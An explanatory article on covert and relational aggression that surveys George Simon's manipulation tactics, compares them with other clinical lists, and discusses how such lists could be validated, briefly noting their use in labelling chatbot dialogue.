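# Covert and relational aggression: the tactic lists, their evidence, and whether they describe chatbots

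## What are covert aggression and relational aggression?

Covert aggression and relational aggression are ways of hurting or controlling people without hitting them or shouting at them. The first term comes from clinical practice. The American psychologist George Simon uses it to mean fighting to win or dominate while hiding the fight. The second comes from research on children, where it means harming someone through their friendships, their reputation or their place in a group. The terms cover some of the same behaviour, and writers often use them interchangeably, but covert aggression is defined by concealment and relational aggression by the type of harm.

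### Open, covert and passive aggression

EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Relational Aggression* defines aggression in the way psychologists usually do, as behaviour intended to cause someone else unwanted harm. By this definition, a punch that misses is still aggression, but a driver who accidentally skids into a cyclist has not committed aggression.

Simon uses the word "aggression" a little differently. He thinks people are always fighting for things, at work, in politics and at home, and that what counts is how they fight. He told Frank, in *The Psychology of Manipulation*, an undated interview, that people are assertive when they fight for something just, with regard for the other side's rights and welfare. They become aggressive when getting their way is all that matters and they do not mind who gets hurt. On this account, harm need not be the aggressor's goal, and often the aggressor is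 simply willing to let someone else be harmed. Most of what Simon describes is proactive aggression, which serves some further end. Chatelois, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *Is sexism associated with the use of relational aggression by young adults?*, distinguish this from reactive aggression, which is an angry response to a perceived threat.

In *Manipulative People*, an excerpt from his book *In Sheep's Clothing*, Simon (2018) divides aggression by how openly people go about it. Overt aggression is fighting in an open, direct and obvious way. Covert aggression is trying to win, dominate or control in ways subtle or deceptive enough to hide one's real intentions. He thinks people usually manipulate each other this way. Most people do it now and then, he says, but only someone who prefers it as a way of dealing with others has what he calls a covert-aggressive personality.

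Passive aggression is an older and much better known term. Counseling Today's *understanding passive aggression* (2006) traces it to the Second World War. The fourth edition of the American diagnostic manual described a lasting pattern of negative attitudes and passive resistance to demands for adequate performance. By the time of that edition's text revision, the diagnosis had been moved to an appendix. Counseling Today reports that several well-regarded clinicians thought this was a mistake. A passive-aggressive person gets back at someone by *not* doing things. They might stall, sulk, or "forget" an errand they resented.

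Simon writes that most people who say "passive-aggressive" really mean covert aggression, and that there is nothing passive about it. The passage comes from his later book *Character Disturbance*, and cryingoutforjustice.blog reproduces it in *Covert aggression is not the same as passive aggression* (2013). A manipulator who works on someone's conscience until they give in has planned and carried out a series of moves. People who call those moves passive miss that an attack is going on, and Simon thinks they respond in the wrong way as a result.

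The distinction includes a theory of motive. Psychodynamic therapists, who work in the tradition that began with Freud, treat habits such as denial and rationalization as defence mechanisms, automatic ways of protecting oneself from painful feelings. Simon thinks this is wrong about aggressors. In his view, a man who denies having hurt his family is mainly trying to make them back off, and a wife who sees him as frightened underneath has already been outmanoeuvred. That may well be true of some people, but it is a claim about motive, and the behaviour can look the same either way.

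Other writers use these terms differently from Simon. Thomas (2023), in *Passive-aggressive behavior*, defines passive aggression as a "covert expression of anger, hostility, or displeasure", which makes it a kind of covert aggression, the usage Simon objects to. Simon's own distinction between the two is also unclear in some cases. In a passage quoted in *This Is How To Deal With Passive Aggressive People* (2018), a popular article on his book, he lists the silent treatment as passive, but someone who stays silent for a week until the other person gives in is actively pursuing a goal.

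### Indirect, relational and social aggression

Researchers who study childhood and adolescence use three overlapping terms. Indirect aggression is harming someone by roundabout means, such as gossip, so that the aggressor can stay unidentified. Relational aggression is harming someone by damaging, or threatening to damage, their relationships or their acceptance by a group. Social aggression is harming someone's standing by influencing the group around them.

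The terms "indirect," "relational" and "social" aggression come from separate research teams. *Direct and indirect aggression and victimization in adolescents* credits "indirect" to Björkqvist and "relational" to Crick and Grotpeter, while *How Can We Help?* credits "social" to Galen and Underwood, who used it in 1997. Archer and Coyne (2005), in *An Integrated Review of Indirect, Relational, and Social Aggression*, concluded that all three are essentially one form of aggression, which people use when a direct attack would do them too much harm. Coyne, Archer and Eslea (2006), in *We're not friends anymore! unless…*, found only limited evidence in adolescents' own reports for distinguishing the three. A 2026 review, *How do we identify potential perpetrators of indirect bullying*, still reserves "relational" for aggression between two people, where one threatens to end the friendship, and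 "social" for turning a group against a victim.

Archer and Coyne probably have the stronger argument, at least for general purposes, and "relational aggression" can serve as the common name. The narrower usages still matter when comparing studies, because researchers may have counted different acts as relational aggression.

### One refusal, four replies

Suppose Leah asks to borrow her friend Tom's car for the weekend, and Tom says no. She could respond in any of these ways.

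| Kind of aggression | What Leah does | What she hides | What she damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | Calls Tom a selfish coward and threatens to scratch the car | Nothing | Tom's feelings, perhaps his car |
| Covert | Says quietly that she had thought he cared whether she got to see her mother | That she is still fighting for the car | Tom's confidence that he was entitled to refuse |
| Relational | Tells their friends that Tom lets people down, and gets them to leave him out of a dinner | Perhaps her own part in it | Tom's friendships and standing |
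| Passive | Says it is fine, then "forgets" the concert tickets she had promised to bring him | Her anger | Tom's evening |

The covert reply is guilt-tripping, one of the tactics on Simon's list, and it is the hardest of the four to be sure about. Leah may really be upset about her mother and may have given up on the car. If so, the same sentence in the same tone is a friend expressing disappointment. The relational act is less ambiguous. People complain about their friends for comfort as well as for revenge, but once Leah has arranged for Tom to miss the dinner, her intent is fairly clear.

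### Where the two ideas meet and where they part

Covert and relational aggression overlap most clearly when someone uses a friendship as leverage. Chatelois and colleagues give two examples of proactive relational aggression: acting cold towards a peer until they give in to a demand, and threatening to share someone's secrets unless they comply. Both would fit in a book on manipulation. If Leah tells Tom that she would hate for this to come between them, she is threatening the friendship and disguising the threat as concern, so her remark is both relational and covert.

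An open threat to end a friendship, such as "Lend me the car or we're finished," is still relational aggression, but it is overt by Simon's definition because the aggression isn't hidden. Coyne and colleagues call this direct relational aggression. Developmental researchers usually use "overt" to mean physical and verbal attacks. Crick and Grotpeter use it this way in *Relational Aggression, Gender, and Social-Psychological Adjustment*, the 1995 article that established the field, so they would classify the same threat as relational rather than overt.

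The meaning of "covert" has drifted in the same way. *The impact of parental co-parenting on relational aggression in adolescents*, a 2025 paper, calls relational aggression a covert form of harm, meaning roughly that it is less obvious than physical aggression. This is much weaker than Simon's sense, in which a person hides their intention from the person they are trying to manipulate. The silent treatment also gets different labels. Simon classes it as passive aggression, while developmental researchers count ignoring a friend as relational aggression.

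Many acts of covert aggression are not relational aggression, and vice versa. Simon describes asking his son whether he had brought his schoolbooks home, and his son replied that the next day's test had been put off until Friday. This is diversion, which Simon sees as a covert move to escape punishment, but it did not damage anyone's friendships or reputation. Spreading a rumour is relational aggression, yet Leah can spread one about Tom without ever speaking to him or wanting anything from him. Simon's tactics mostly work in conversation with the person whose compliance the manipulator wants, while relational aggression often needs a third party and can happen without any conversation with the target.

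### What each tradition was for

Simon told Frank that his clients came to him depressed and confused, feeling crazy without knowing why, and that they always half suspected someone in their lives. He collected their stories for years, then wrote *In Sheep's Clothing* to give such people names for what was happening to them. He writes that learning to recognise an aggressive move was the most empowering experience for the victims he worked with. In its blurb for the book, Parkhurst Brothers also promises tools for personal empowerment and ways to redefine the rules of engagement with an abuser.

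A list meant to help clients notice pressure can have overlapping categories. If a remark is partly guilt-tripping and partly shaming, it doesn't matter which label the client picks, so long as she notices the pressure. False alarms are a bigger worry. Simon tells readers that when someone does not respond directly to an issue, they can "safely assume" that the person is trying to evade them. This assumption is decent protection for somebody who lives with a habitual manipulator, but as a general rule it would wrongly accuse many people who were tired or had misheard the question.

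His advice also fits poorly with his definition. He defines covert aggression by its hidden intention, yet he urges readers to judge the behaviour itself and not get caught up in what the aggressor may be thinking. That works for a client, who needs to stop the harm whatever the intention. It doesn't work for a researcher who wants to count covert aggression, because without knowing Leah's intention, the researcher can't tell whether she is manipulating her friend or is just disappointed.

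Earlier studies had found boys, as a group, to be more aggressive than girls. Crick and Grotpeter suspected that researchers had not been measuring the forms of aggression that girls used. They assessed 491 children in the third to sixth grades, roughly eight to twelve years old, by asking classmates to name those who fitted particular descriptions. The categories of aggression had to be distinct, because a comparison of boys with girls would mean very little if the same act could fit more than one category.

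Another advantage of counting is that the results can contradict the researcher's expectations. Crick and Grotpeter thought relational aggression was typical of girls. *Direct and indirect aggression and victimization in adolescents*, a large later meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), found girls more indirectly aggressive than boys, but by a trivial amount. Researchers can't correct a tactic list in this way until someone turns it into a measure.

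### Reliability, factor analysis and construct validity

Three technical terms come up whenever researchers ask whether such a measure is any good.

A questionnaire is reliable if its items give consistent results, or if the same person gets much the same score a few weeks later when nothing has changed. In *Transactional Links between Teacher–Adolescent Support, Relatedness, and Aggression at School*, Jiménez, León and colleagues (2021) followed 654 Spanish adolescents and checked the reliability of their questionnaires with a statistic called omega. Omega runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the share of the variation in people's total scores that comes from what the items have in common. Their scale for teacher support scored between 0.79 and 0.85, so roughly a fifth or less of the variation came from noise or the quirks of single questions.

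Factor analysis uses correlations to find which items belong together. For example, several hundred pupils might report how often they hit, insult, gossip and leave people out. If those who hit also tend to insult, and those who gossip also tend to exclude, but hitting is less closely correlated with gossiping, then two underlying tendencies, or factors, describe the answers better than one. *Direct and indirect aggression and victimization in adolescents* reports that several studies have found roughly this pattern, with physical attacks and open verbal attacks forming one factor and the manipulation of relationships forming another. Insults therefore group with hitting rather than with rumours, even though insults and rumours are both verbal. Jiménez and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify in advance which items should group together and then test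 how well the answers fit.

The researcher names the factors that factor analysis finds, and may name them wrongly. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after, and it is the hardest of the three to establish. Suppose a questionnaire asks people how often their partner makes them feel guilty on purpose. The answers might be consistent and form a single factor, but still mostly reflect how unhappy people are in the relationship. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the scores with something outside the questionnaire, such as recordings of the couple arguing, and check that the scores add information beyond a general measure of unhappiness.

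The tactic lists now matter for chatbots because they supply ready-made categories for labelling dialogue. Anyone counting how often a chatbot's replies contain guilt-tripping or diversion needs such categories first.

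## What tactics do the clinical lists contain?

The best-known list of covert tactics, in chapter 9 of George Simon's *In Sheep's Clothing*, has two versions. In the older text, Simon describes fourteen tactics: denial, selective inattention, rationalization, diversion, lying, covert intimidation, guilt-tripping, shaming, playing the victim, vilifying the victim, playing the servant, seduction, projecting the blame and minimization. A reader who reviewed the book on Goodreads in January 2011 counted eighteen. The extra four are evasion, feigning innocence, feigning ignorance or confusion, and brandishing anger.

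Those four probably date from the revised edition of 2010. In *Манипулаторите*, the Bulgarian translation of that edition, Simon (2014) thanks readers whose emails and blog posts helped him revise the book, and mentions important new content. A second Goodreads reader listed the original fourteen in 2015 from an interlibrary loan copy, presumably an older one.

Simon's older text already covered most of the added tactics. In it, he described denial as a way of "playing innocent", selective inattention as playing dumb, and vague answers as a slick way of lying. Only brandishing anger had no obvious place before. The number of tactics therefore depends partly on how finely Simon chose to divide them.

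He illustrates the list with a few cases, which the book describes as fictionalised versions of real events. Joe insists that his daughter Lisa get top marks, and his wife Mary thinks he is too hard on Lisa. Amanda is in trouble at school, and her mother Jenny is trying to discipline her. James is a minister who wants a seat on his church's Elders' Council. Al is Don's boss.

Simon doesn't group the tactics, but they are easier to follow in three groups: those that deflect a complaint, those that put pressure on someone, and those in which the manipulator acts out a role. Several of his examples would fit in more than one group.

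### Fending off a complaint

Denial is refusing to admit having done something harmful. It makes the other person feel unjustified in raising the matter. In one of Simon's examples, Mary told Joe several times that he was being insensitive and ruthless with his daughter, Lisa. He denied it, and persuaded Mary that what felt to her like aggression was really conscientiousness and fatherly concern. Simon distinguishes this from the denial of someone who can't yet bear to accept a loved one's recent death, which he agrees is mostly a defence against pain.

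Someone who minimizes admits that something happened but disputes how bad it was. Simon calls this a mixture of denial and rationalization. The 2011 Goodreads reader gives the example of a man who says he barely touched a woman and that she doesn't even have a bruise. If she keeps complaining, she seems to be making a fuss.

Rationalization is offering an excuse for harmful behaviour that makes just enough sense for a reasonably conscientious person to accept it. When Lisa wanted to see a counsellor, Joe told Mary that a concerned parent ought to know his own daughter better than a dispassionate outsider. This worked on Mary because plenty of parents sincerely believe it. Simon adds that a good excuse quiets any qualms the aggressor might have.

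Simon uses "projecting the blame" to mean finding a scapegoat. The 2015 Goodreads reader imagines a drinker who tells his partner that he has started drinking again because she doesn't support him enough. She then has to defend her own conduct, and they stop talking about his. Psychologists often use "projection" differently, to mean unconsciously seeing one's own feelings in other people.

In selective inattention, the aggressor doesn't take in the complaint. Amanda wouldn't listen when Jenny tried to explain that she was losing privileges because of how she behaved, or when her teachers tried to tell her how to improve her marks. Simon argues that listening to advice and acting on it is a form of submission, and that Amanda does not submit easily. The tactic looks the same as ordinary teenage inattention, and it wears people down because they can't argue with someone who won't engage.

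Diversion is changing the subject to move attention away from one's conduct. Don asked Al whether Al planned to replace him. Al replied by talking about whether he was happy with Don's sales, as though Don had asked about that. Don felt less anxious and thought he had got an answer. Al's reply may have been true, and it was about Don's job, so Don would have had to compare it closely with his question to notice that Al hadn't answered. Simon's son changed the subject much more obviously when he answered a question about his schoolbooks with news about a test.

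Evasion is close to diversion, but the evader stays on the subject and says nothing definite about it. The 2011 reader's example is someone who is asked directly what they did and answers that they aren't sure and that they did a lot of things. The questioner has nothing specific to check or challenge, and may feel rude asking again. The two tactics can overlap. Simon calls his son's reply both "evasive and diversionary", and says it also contained a rationalization.

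In discussing lying, Simon focuses mostly on what people leave out. He points out that courts make witnesses swear to tell the whole truth because a person can mislead without saying anything false. For example, a man selling a car might mention that it passed its last inspection, but not that it failed the two before. Simon advises people who suspect a manipulator to ask for specific information they can confirm.

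Feigning innocence means pretending to have done nothing wrong or to have meant no harm. Feigning confusion means pretending not to know what the other person is talking about. The 2011 reader treats them as basically the same tactic. Suppose a woman passes on something her friend told her in confidence. When the friend confronts her, she looks baffled, as someone who had really forgotten would, and asks, "What secret?" The friend may start to wonder whether she ever said it was a secret.

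### Putting pressure on someone

Covert intimidation means making veiled threats, which keep the target anxious without giving them anything to object to. In the 2015 reader's example, a boss remarks how hard it is to find a new job these days. If the employee protests, the boss can say he was only talking about the economy. Simon treats guilt-tripping and shaming as special kinds of intimidation, although he also gives each its own entry.

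Simon writes that a manipulator can guilt-trip someone just by suggesting that they are selfish or don't care enough. A conscientious person immediately feels bad and is too busy doubting themselves to hold their ground. Simon opens the revised edition with a couple very like Joe and Mary. When the wife suggests that the family might need counselling, her husband asks whether she is saying that he is mentally ill. She hadn't said that, but she feels guilty for bringing up counselling, and they end up discussing whether she has insulted him.

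Shaming is the use of put-downs and sarcasm to make people feel inadequate so that they defer. Joe announced that any good parent would do what he was doing for Lisa, implying that Mary would be a bad parent if she didn't do the same, and she gave way. According to Simon, a glance or tone of voice is sometimes enough.

Simon's examples don't fit neatly with the common distinction between guilt, which is about something one has done, and shame, which is about what one is like. He says that Joe was shaming Mary for not being as concerned a parent as he was, and guilt-tripping her for not being as conscientious as he pretended to be, but it would be hard to say which of Joe's words were the shaming and which were the guilt-tripping.

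Another of Joe's remarks shows that a tactic and a good argument can occur together. He wanted Lisa tested for a learning disability, and began by wondering aloud about the credentials of the doctor he was speaking to. He then said that her marks wouldn't have slipped so far for no reason, and that nobody could rule out a disability without testing her. Simon presents the whole remark as shaming. The comment about credentials probably was, but the rest might have been correct.

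Brandishing anger means flaring up whenever someone raises a problem. If a woman asks her husband where their savings have gone and he starts shouting, she may spend the evening calming him down and never hear about the money, and she may not ask next time. Open anger belongs on a list of covert tactics only if it is partly for show, which the person on the receiving end would find very hard to tell.

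### Playing a part

Playing the victim works because most people can't stand to see someone suffer and will try to help. Amanda said that her teacher and her mother, Jenny, both hated her. Jenny sometimes doubted this, but she had come to see Amanda as the victim of very unfair treatment. In the introduction to the revised edition, Simon describes another mother, whose daughter threatens to leave home and says she wishes she had never been born. The mother has noticed that the girl says these things only when someone is disciplining her or when she wants something. This timing is better evidence of a tactic than the words themselves, though an unhappy child might also speak up about her unhappiness when she is being punished.

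Simon told Frank that in joint sessions he has had to confront men about playing the victim more often than he can count. He said he had expected it to be something women do, which many people also believe.

Vilifying the victim means making the other person look like the aggressor, so that one's own attack passes for self-defence. When Amanda accused Jenny of always saying mean things, Jenny felt like a bully and backed off. Simon says manipulators often combine this with playing the victim, which he called a "double whammy" when he spoke to Frank. The 2011 Goodreads reader took the tactic to mean plain insults, such as calling one's partner boring or stupid. Simon would probably class subtle insults of this kind as shaming and the rest as overt aggression.

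Playing the servant means disguising ambition as service to a nobler cause. One of Simon's examples is James, who eagerly attended more church activities than he needed to while habitually neglecting his family. Anyone who complained about James would have seemed to be complaining about the church. Simon also describes a television evangelist who told his followers that God would take him unless he raised eight million dollars. Simon thinks the evangelist was fighting to save his business.

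Simon uses "seduction" to mean charming and flattering people until they lower their guard. It need not be sexual. In one of his examples, Al knows that people want to feel valued, so he tells them that they are. Don would find out how little he mattered to Al only when he got in Al's way. Simon thinks cult leaders such as Jim Jones and David Koresh were highly skilled at this. In ordinary life, good bosses praise people too, and the difference may not show until there is a conflict.

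### Are the tactics attacks or defences?

Simon's main theoretical claim is that all these moves are attacks. In the revised edition he gives a historical reason why therapists mistake them for defences. Freud treated patients in a very repressive period, and many of them suffered from too much guilt and shame. His followers then applied what he learned from this small group to everyone. Simon believes that therapists today increasingly see people with the opposite problem, too little control over their impulses, and that the old theories don't help much with them.

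He gives no figures for this change. A reader could also accept his account of Freud's patients and still think that some aggressive people are frightened.

Simon's own descriptions also allow for some defence. He says a rationalization can quiet a person's qualms of conscience, which is what an ego defence is supposed to do. He says only that aggressors are *primarily* fighting for something they want, which is a more modest claim and probably a more defensible one. Joe could therefore be protecting his picture of himself as a good father and getting his way with the same sentence.

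The second part of the theory is that the tactics work on conscientious people. Simon writes that the more conscientious someone is, the better guilt works as a weapon against them, while a conscientious person can't make a manipulator feel bad however hard they try. He suggested to Frank that anyone who doubts this should try guilt-tripping a grandiose narcissist. On this view, the manipulator has an unfair advantage because the conscientious person minds being in the wrong and the manipulator doesn't.

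This explains guilt-tripping and shaming well, and also playing the victim, which relies on sympathy. It explains the other tactics on the list much less well. Al's flattery worked because Don wanted to feel important, and the diversion worked because Don didn't compare the answer with his question. A selfish employee could have fallen for both, and a threat about the job market would frighten even someone with no conscience.

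Elsewhere Simon gives more general reasons why the tactics work. Victims can't point to clear evidence that anyone is attacking them, so they don't trust their own suspicions. The tactics also upset victims and put them on the defensive, which makes it hard to think clearly. These reasons would apply to almost anyone, so conscience is probably one of several weaknesses that manipulators exploit.

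### Are they conscious or automatic?

In a passage from *Character Disturbance* reproduced on cryingoutforjustice.blog, Simon calls manipulators' tactics deliberate and calculating. He told Frank that manipulators know exactly what they're doing, and added, "Otherwise they wouldn't be doing it." This is a weak argument, because people do many things without knowing why.

*In Sheep's Clothing* is less definite. In it, Simon says denial is a way of lying to oneself as well as others, and that James had perhaps convinced even himself that his motives were pure. He also says we should think of these behaviours as offensive tactics even if they appear "automatic" or "unconscious".

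The problem is clearest in the case of Amanda, whose mother, Jenny, asked Simon whether she could risk being firm if her daughter truly believed that her mother hated her. Simon answered that it hardly mattered whether Amanda had come to believe her own distortions, because Jenny was letting the supposed belief excuse Amanda's behaviour. This seems sensible advice for a parent, since a child can be sincerely upset and still need to do her homework. But Simon defines covert aggression as fighting while hiding one's true intentions. If Amanda really thinks that her mother hates her, and says so, it isn't clear what she is hiding.

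Simon can partly answer this by appealing to habit. According to What Is Codependency's *Covert Tactics Manipulators Use to Control and Confuse You*, he thinks manipulators use their tactics so often that they no longer think about them and act by reflex, but are still conscious of what they are doing. Experienced drivers change gear in roughly this way: they don't plan the movement, but they could tell you what they had just done and why. Al may well dodge the question if asked the same about a tactic.

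Habits can also form without such understanding, and Simon's account of childhood suggests how. He told Frank that small children learn to play on their parents' consciences because fighting openly doesn't work, and that each success makes them more likely to do it again. A child could learn this just because crying gets results, without understanding how her mother's conscience works, and she might keep the habit as an adult without ever understanding it.

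Simon's best evidence for awareness is that James put the Lord's work aside for a weekend once he learned that he might lose the seat on the Elders' Council because of his marital problems. Simon concludes that James had known underneath that he was being dishonest. The episode shows that James could change his behaviour when he had a reason to, but not what he had believed before. People who sincerely think that their work comes first also tend to reconsider when putting it first threatens something they want.

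The claim also doesn't apply to everyone. Simon told Frank that the older view, that people are mostly unaware of why they act, still holds for people he calls neurotic, meaning those whose conscience conflicts with their impulses. So to know whether a remark was deliberate, we would first need to know what sort of person made it. Usually we would have to work that out from how they talk, which makes the reasoning circular.

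### How other lists compare

The psychiatrist Samuel Yochelson and the psychologist Stanton Samenow described similar tactics before Simon did. They worked with offenders at St Elizabeths Hospital in Washington, D.C., and published the first volumes of *The Criminal Personality* in the 1970s. The book describes many "thinking errors", along with tactics that offenders used to frustrate the people trying to change them. An offender might be vague, change the subject, minimize what he had done, tell the interviewer what he thought the interviewer wanted to hear, or put the interviewer on the defensive. The book also describes a "victim stance", in which an offender presents himself as the injured party when someone holds him to account.

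The Norwegian social psychologist Berit Ås described her master suppression techniques in the late 1970s. She wanted to help women recognise how men kept them down, for example in political debates. Her original five are making someone invisible, ridiculing them, withholding information, the double bind, and heaping blame or shame on them. In a meeting, colleagues might make a woman invisible by chatting or leafing through their papers when it is her turn to speak. In a double bind, she is wrong whatever she does. For example, she is too slow if she works carefully and sloppy if she works fast. Ås later added commenting on people's appearance when it is irrelevant, and using or threatening force.

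Both individuals and dominant groups use her techniques, and a group can use them without anyone intending to. For example, six people can ignore a seventh without any of them having decided to. Some of the techniques are also relational aggression. Leaving a colleague out of the dinner where the others make the real decision both withholds information from her and excludes her.

Staff at a domestic violence programme in Duluth, Minnesota, drew up the "Power and Control Wheel" in the 1980s from the accounts of women with violent partners. The diagram has eight segments inside a rim that stands for physical and sexual violence. One segment, "minimizing, denying and blaming", covers making light of the abuse, saying that it didn't happen and saying that the woman caused it. Others cover threats, isolation, money and the use of children. The rim matters because it places these tactics in the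 context of violence, and a man who tells his wife that she is exaggerating is doing something much worse if he hit her the night before.

The therapist Susan Forward popularised the term "emotional blackmail" with her 1997 book of that name, which she wrote with Donna Frazier. She argues that blackmailers rely on fear, obligation and guilt, which she shortens to FOG, and she describes four types of blackmailer by the kind of threat they make. If Leah still wanted Tom's car, she could try any of them:

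- As a punisher, she would tell Tom that he'll be sorry if he refuses.
- As a self-punisher, she would say that she'll hurt herself if he refuses.
- As a sufferer, she would say that she'll just have to sit at home, then, thinking about her mother.
- As a tantalizer, she would hint that she might put in a good word for him at work.

Simon's list omits threats of self-harm, which Forward covers with the self-punisher. The 2011 Goodreads reader noticed the omission and added these threats as a nineteenth tactic. Listing them as manipulation is risky because someone who says they might hurt themselves may be in real danger, whatever effect the words have on other people.

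Some critics think the idea of emotional blackmail is too easy to use against people. The anthropologist Daniel Miller objects that popular psychology has turned it into a defence against any consideration for others. Forward's account also has the same problem with intent as Simon's, and the word "blackmail" makes it worse because it suggests premeditation. Someone afraid of losing a partner might say all of these things on impulse.

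In *Who's Pulling Your Strings?* (2004), the psychologist Harriet Braiker uses categories from research on learning to describe how manipulators train people. Positive reinforcement includes praise, charm and shows of sympathy. Negative reinforcement means removing something unpleasant when the target complies. Intermittent reinforcement means rewarding the target only some of the time, which keeps them trying. Punishment includes sulking, guilt trips and the silent treatment. The last category is traumatic one-trial learning, in which a single frightening outburst teaches the target never to provoke another.

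Braiker's categories describe how a remark affects someone's later behaviour, while most of Simon's describe the remark itself. The same guilt trip could therefore be punishment when it follows a refusal and negative reinforcement when it stops once the target gives in. Intermittent reinforcement can't be identified from a single sentence because it appears only over weeks, as someone is nice on some days and cold on others.

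The table compares the six lists. A dash means a list has no close equivalent, and many of the matches are approximate.

| Move | Simon | Yochelson and Samenow | Duluth wheel | Ås | Forward | Braiker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying or playing down harm | Denial, minimization | Minimization | Minimizing, denying | – | – | – |
| Shifting blame | Projecting the blame, vilifying the victim | Victim stance | Blaming | Blame and shame | – | – |
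| Dodging the question | Diversion, evasion | Diversion, vagueness | – | – | – | – |
| Ignoring someone | Selective inattention | Selective attention | Not taking her concerns seriously | Making invisible | – | Silent treatment |
| Causing guilt or shame | Guilt-tripping, shaming | Putting others on the defensive | Part of emotional abuse | Ridicule, blame and shame | Guilt, the sufferer | Guilt trips |
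| Threats and anger | Covert intimidation, brandishing anger | Anger | Threats, intimidation | Force (added later) | Punisher, self-punisher | Punishment, one-trial learning |
| Charm or reward | Seduction | Saying what others want to hear | – | – | Tantalizer | Positive reinforcement |
| Posing as a servant | Playing the servant | – | – | – | – | – |
| Double bind | – | – | – | Double bind | – | – |
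| Using isolation, money or children | – | – | Three separate segments | – | – | – |
| Rewarding only sometimes | – | – | – | – | – | Intermittent reinforcement |

All six lists include some form of threats, anger, and making people feel guilty or ashamed. These are also the tactics a victim would notice most easily. Tactics that only one author lists mostly reflect the setting that author had in mind. Ås was thinking about meetings, where a woman may face several critics at once, and the women in Duluth shared homes, children and bank accounts with the men who hurt them.

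Denial and minimization appear in the lists written about people who had already done harm and had to answer for it. Yochelson and Samenow interviewed offenders, the Duluth programme dealt with violent men, and many of Simon's examples begin with a complaint. Forward and Braiker start from a demand, and if Leah has only asked for the car, she doesn't need to deny anything yet.

Of the tactics that recur across the lists, diversion and evasion appear in the fewest. Only Simon and the two prison-hospital researchers, Yochelson and Samenow, give them separate entries, and they were writing about people with something to hide from whoever was questioning them. The two lists are also not independent. In his note to the revised edition, Simon names Yochelson and Samenow, along with the psychopathy researcher Robert Hare, among the few people who had seen the need for a new approach when he was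 starting out. He says the early research on disturbed characters inspired him and helped him confirm his own observations. He may have noticed diversion in his own clients anyway, but the earlier work gave him a reason to look for it.

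## Have the clinical lists been validated?

A limited search found no questionnaire, factor analysis or rater study that uses George Simon's list of tactics, though one may exist. The list could be accurate even if nobody has tested it, but for now the evidence for it is Simon's clinical experience and the testimony of readers who recognise someone they know in it.

### What validation would take

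Researchers would first check the list's contents. They might send Simon's definitions to ten clinicians who hadn't read his book and ask each one separately whether every tactic belongs and what is missing. If most wanted to drop open anger or add threats of self-harm, the list would need revising. The nearest thing to such a check is the overlap between Simon's list and other authors' lists, which is mildly encouraging, although not all of those lists were independent of his.

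Next, several people would label the same remarks without consulting each other. Raw agreement is misleading when a tactic is rare. Suppose two raters read 100 remarks and each marks ten as guilt-tripping, but only five of their choices match. They also agree that 85 remarks are not guilt-tripping, so they agree on 90 out of 100. Two people who each marked ten remarks at random would agree on about 82. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance (90 minus 82) by the most possible beyond chance (100 minus 82). That gives 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters using Simon's definitions might not agree much more than this, since Simon himself put three labels on his son's one reply about the schoolbooks. Researchers have since asked people to label similar tactics in written dialogue, which is the closest anyone has come to this step.

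The tactics should also separate statistically. If the people who guilt-trip their partners are nearly always the ones who shame them, the two names may describe a single habit. Buss, Gomes and colleagues (1987) analysed their own list of tactics this way in *Tactics of Manipulation*. Their two studies examined how people get others to do things and how they get them to stop. Factor analyses of four questionnaires produced six types of tactic: charm, silent treatment, coercion, reason, regression (such as sulking and whining) and debasement (humbling oneself). People tended to use the same tactics in different situations, but they used charm more to get someone to do something, and coercion and the silent treatment more to get someone to stop.

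This doesn't confirm Simon's list. Buss and colleagues counted giving reasons as a tactic of manipulation, so they were studying influence in general. They also didn't ask how people answer a complaint, so diversion and evasion had little chance to appear. In later work on close relationships, Buss found twelve types of tactic, one of which, "hardball", combined threats, deception and aggression, whereas Simon lists lying and intimidation separately. Some of Simon's fourteen or eighteen tactics would probably merge too in a similar analysis.

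A good measure of covert tactics should also correlate with measures of similar traits, and much less with measures of unrelated ones. People who use many covert tactics should score fairly high on existing manipulativeness questionnaires, such as the Mach-IV, which measures cynical and calculating attitudes to other people, but their scores should have much less to do with general unhappiness. Researchers can't match tactics to existing scales by name alone. For example, Austin and O'Donnell's Managing the Emotions of Others Scale (2013) has a factor called diversion, but there the word means cheering someone up by distracting them.

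Finally, the scores should predict harm. Researchers could record couples arguing, have strangers count the tactics, and interview both partners a year later. If the people who faced more guilt-tripping became more depressed or more afraid to disagree, even after allowing for how they felt at the start, that would be good evidence that the tactic matters. Studies of guilt, minimization and dodging questions are relevant to parts of this.

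Psychologists have done much of this validation work for related ideas. *Development and validation of an explicit aggressive beliefs and attitudes scale* describes a questionnaire tested on seven samples totalling 3,533 people. Its developers found six related factors and showed that the scores added information beyond other measures of aggression and people's wish to look good. *Development and Psychometric Properties of the Test of Passive Aggression* (Schanz, Equit and colleagues, 2021) does something similar for passive aggression, which researchers had studied much less than the active kind.

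The beliefs questionnaire also suggests that playing the victim is hard to measure. One of its six factors is the belief that powerful people victimise you. Someone who sincerely believes this will sound much like someone who is pretending to.

### Where Simon's cases came from

The "clinical case research" Simon mentioned to Frank consisted largely of his clients' stories, so he often heard one side of a quarrel. He did meet some of the other people in joint sessions, and he has worked as a supervising psychologist for Arkansas's prison department.

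He had expected men to be more openly aggressive and women more covertly aggressive. He found little difference, which shows that he wasn't simply confirming what he already thought. But the finding only covers people who came to his practice, and he had no comparison group.

Simon has acknowledged this kind of problem, though on a narrower question. When Frank asked whether manipulators grow out of the behavior, Simon said that his experience was biased because he knew only the people who came to him, and that he didn't know of any objective research on the question. Many of those people had turned him away and then come back decades later, after failed marriages and broken careers, but he couldn't say what proportion of manipulators they were.

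He was talking only about whether manipulators change, but selection also affects the list. Imagine 1,000 couples, in 50 of which one partner is a habitual manipulator. Suppose someone says "After all I've done for you" in 40 of those 50 couples, and also in 190 of the other 950, where the speaker is simply hurt. Of the 230 couples in which the phrase is used, 190, or 83 per cent, do not include a manipulator. A therapist whose clients nearly all come from the 50 will hear the phrase often, and almost always from a manipulator, but he would be wrong to suspect everyone who uses it.

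Simon's list may also be missing some tactics. People who never notice the pressure have no reason to tell a therapist about it, so he may have heard least about the tactics that work best.

### Inferring motive from effect

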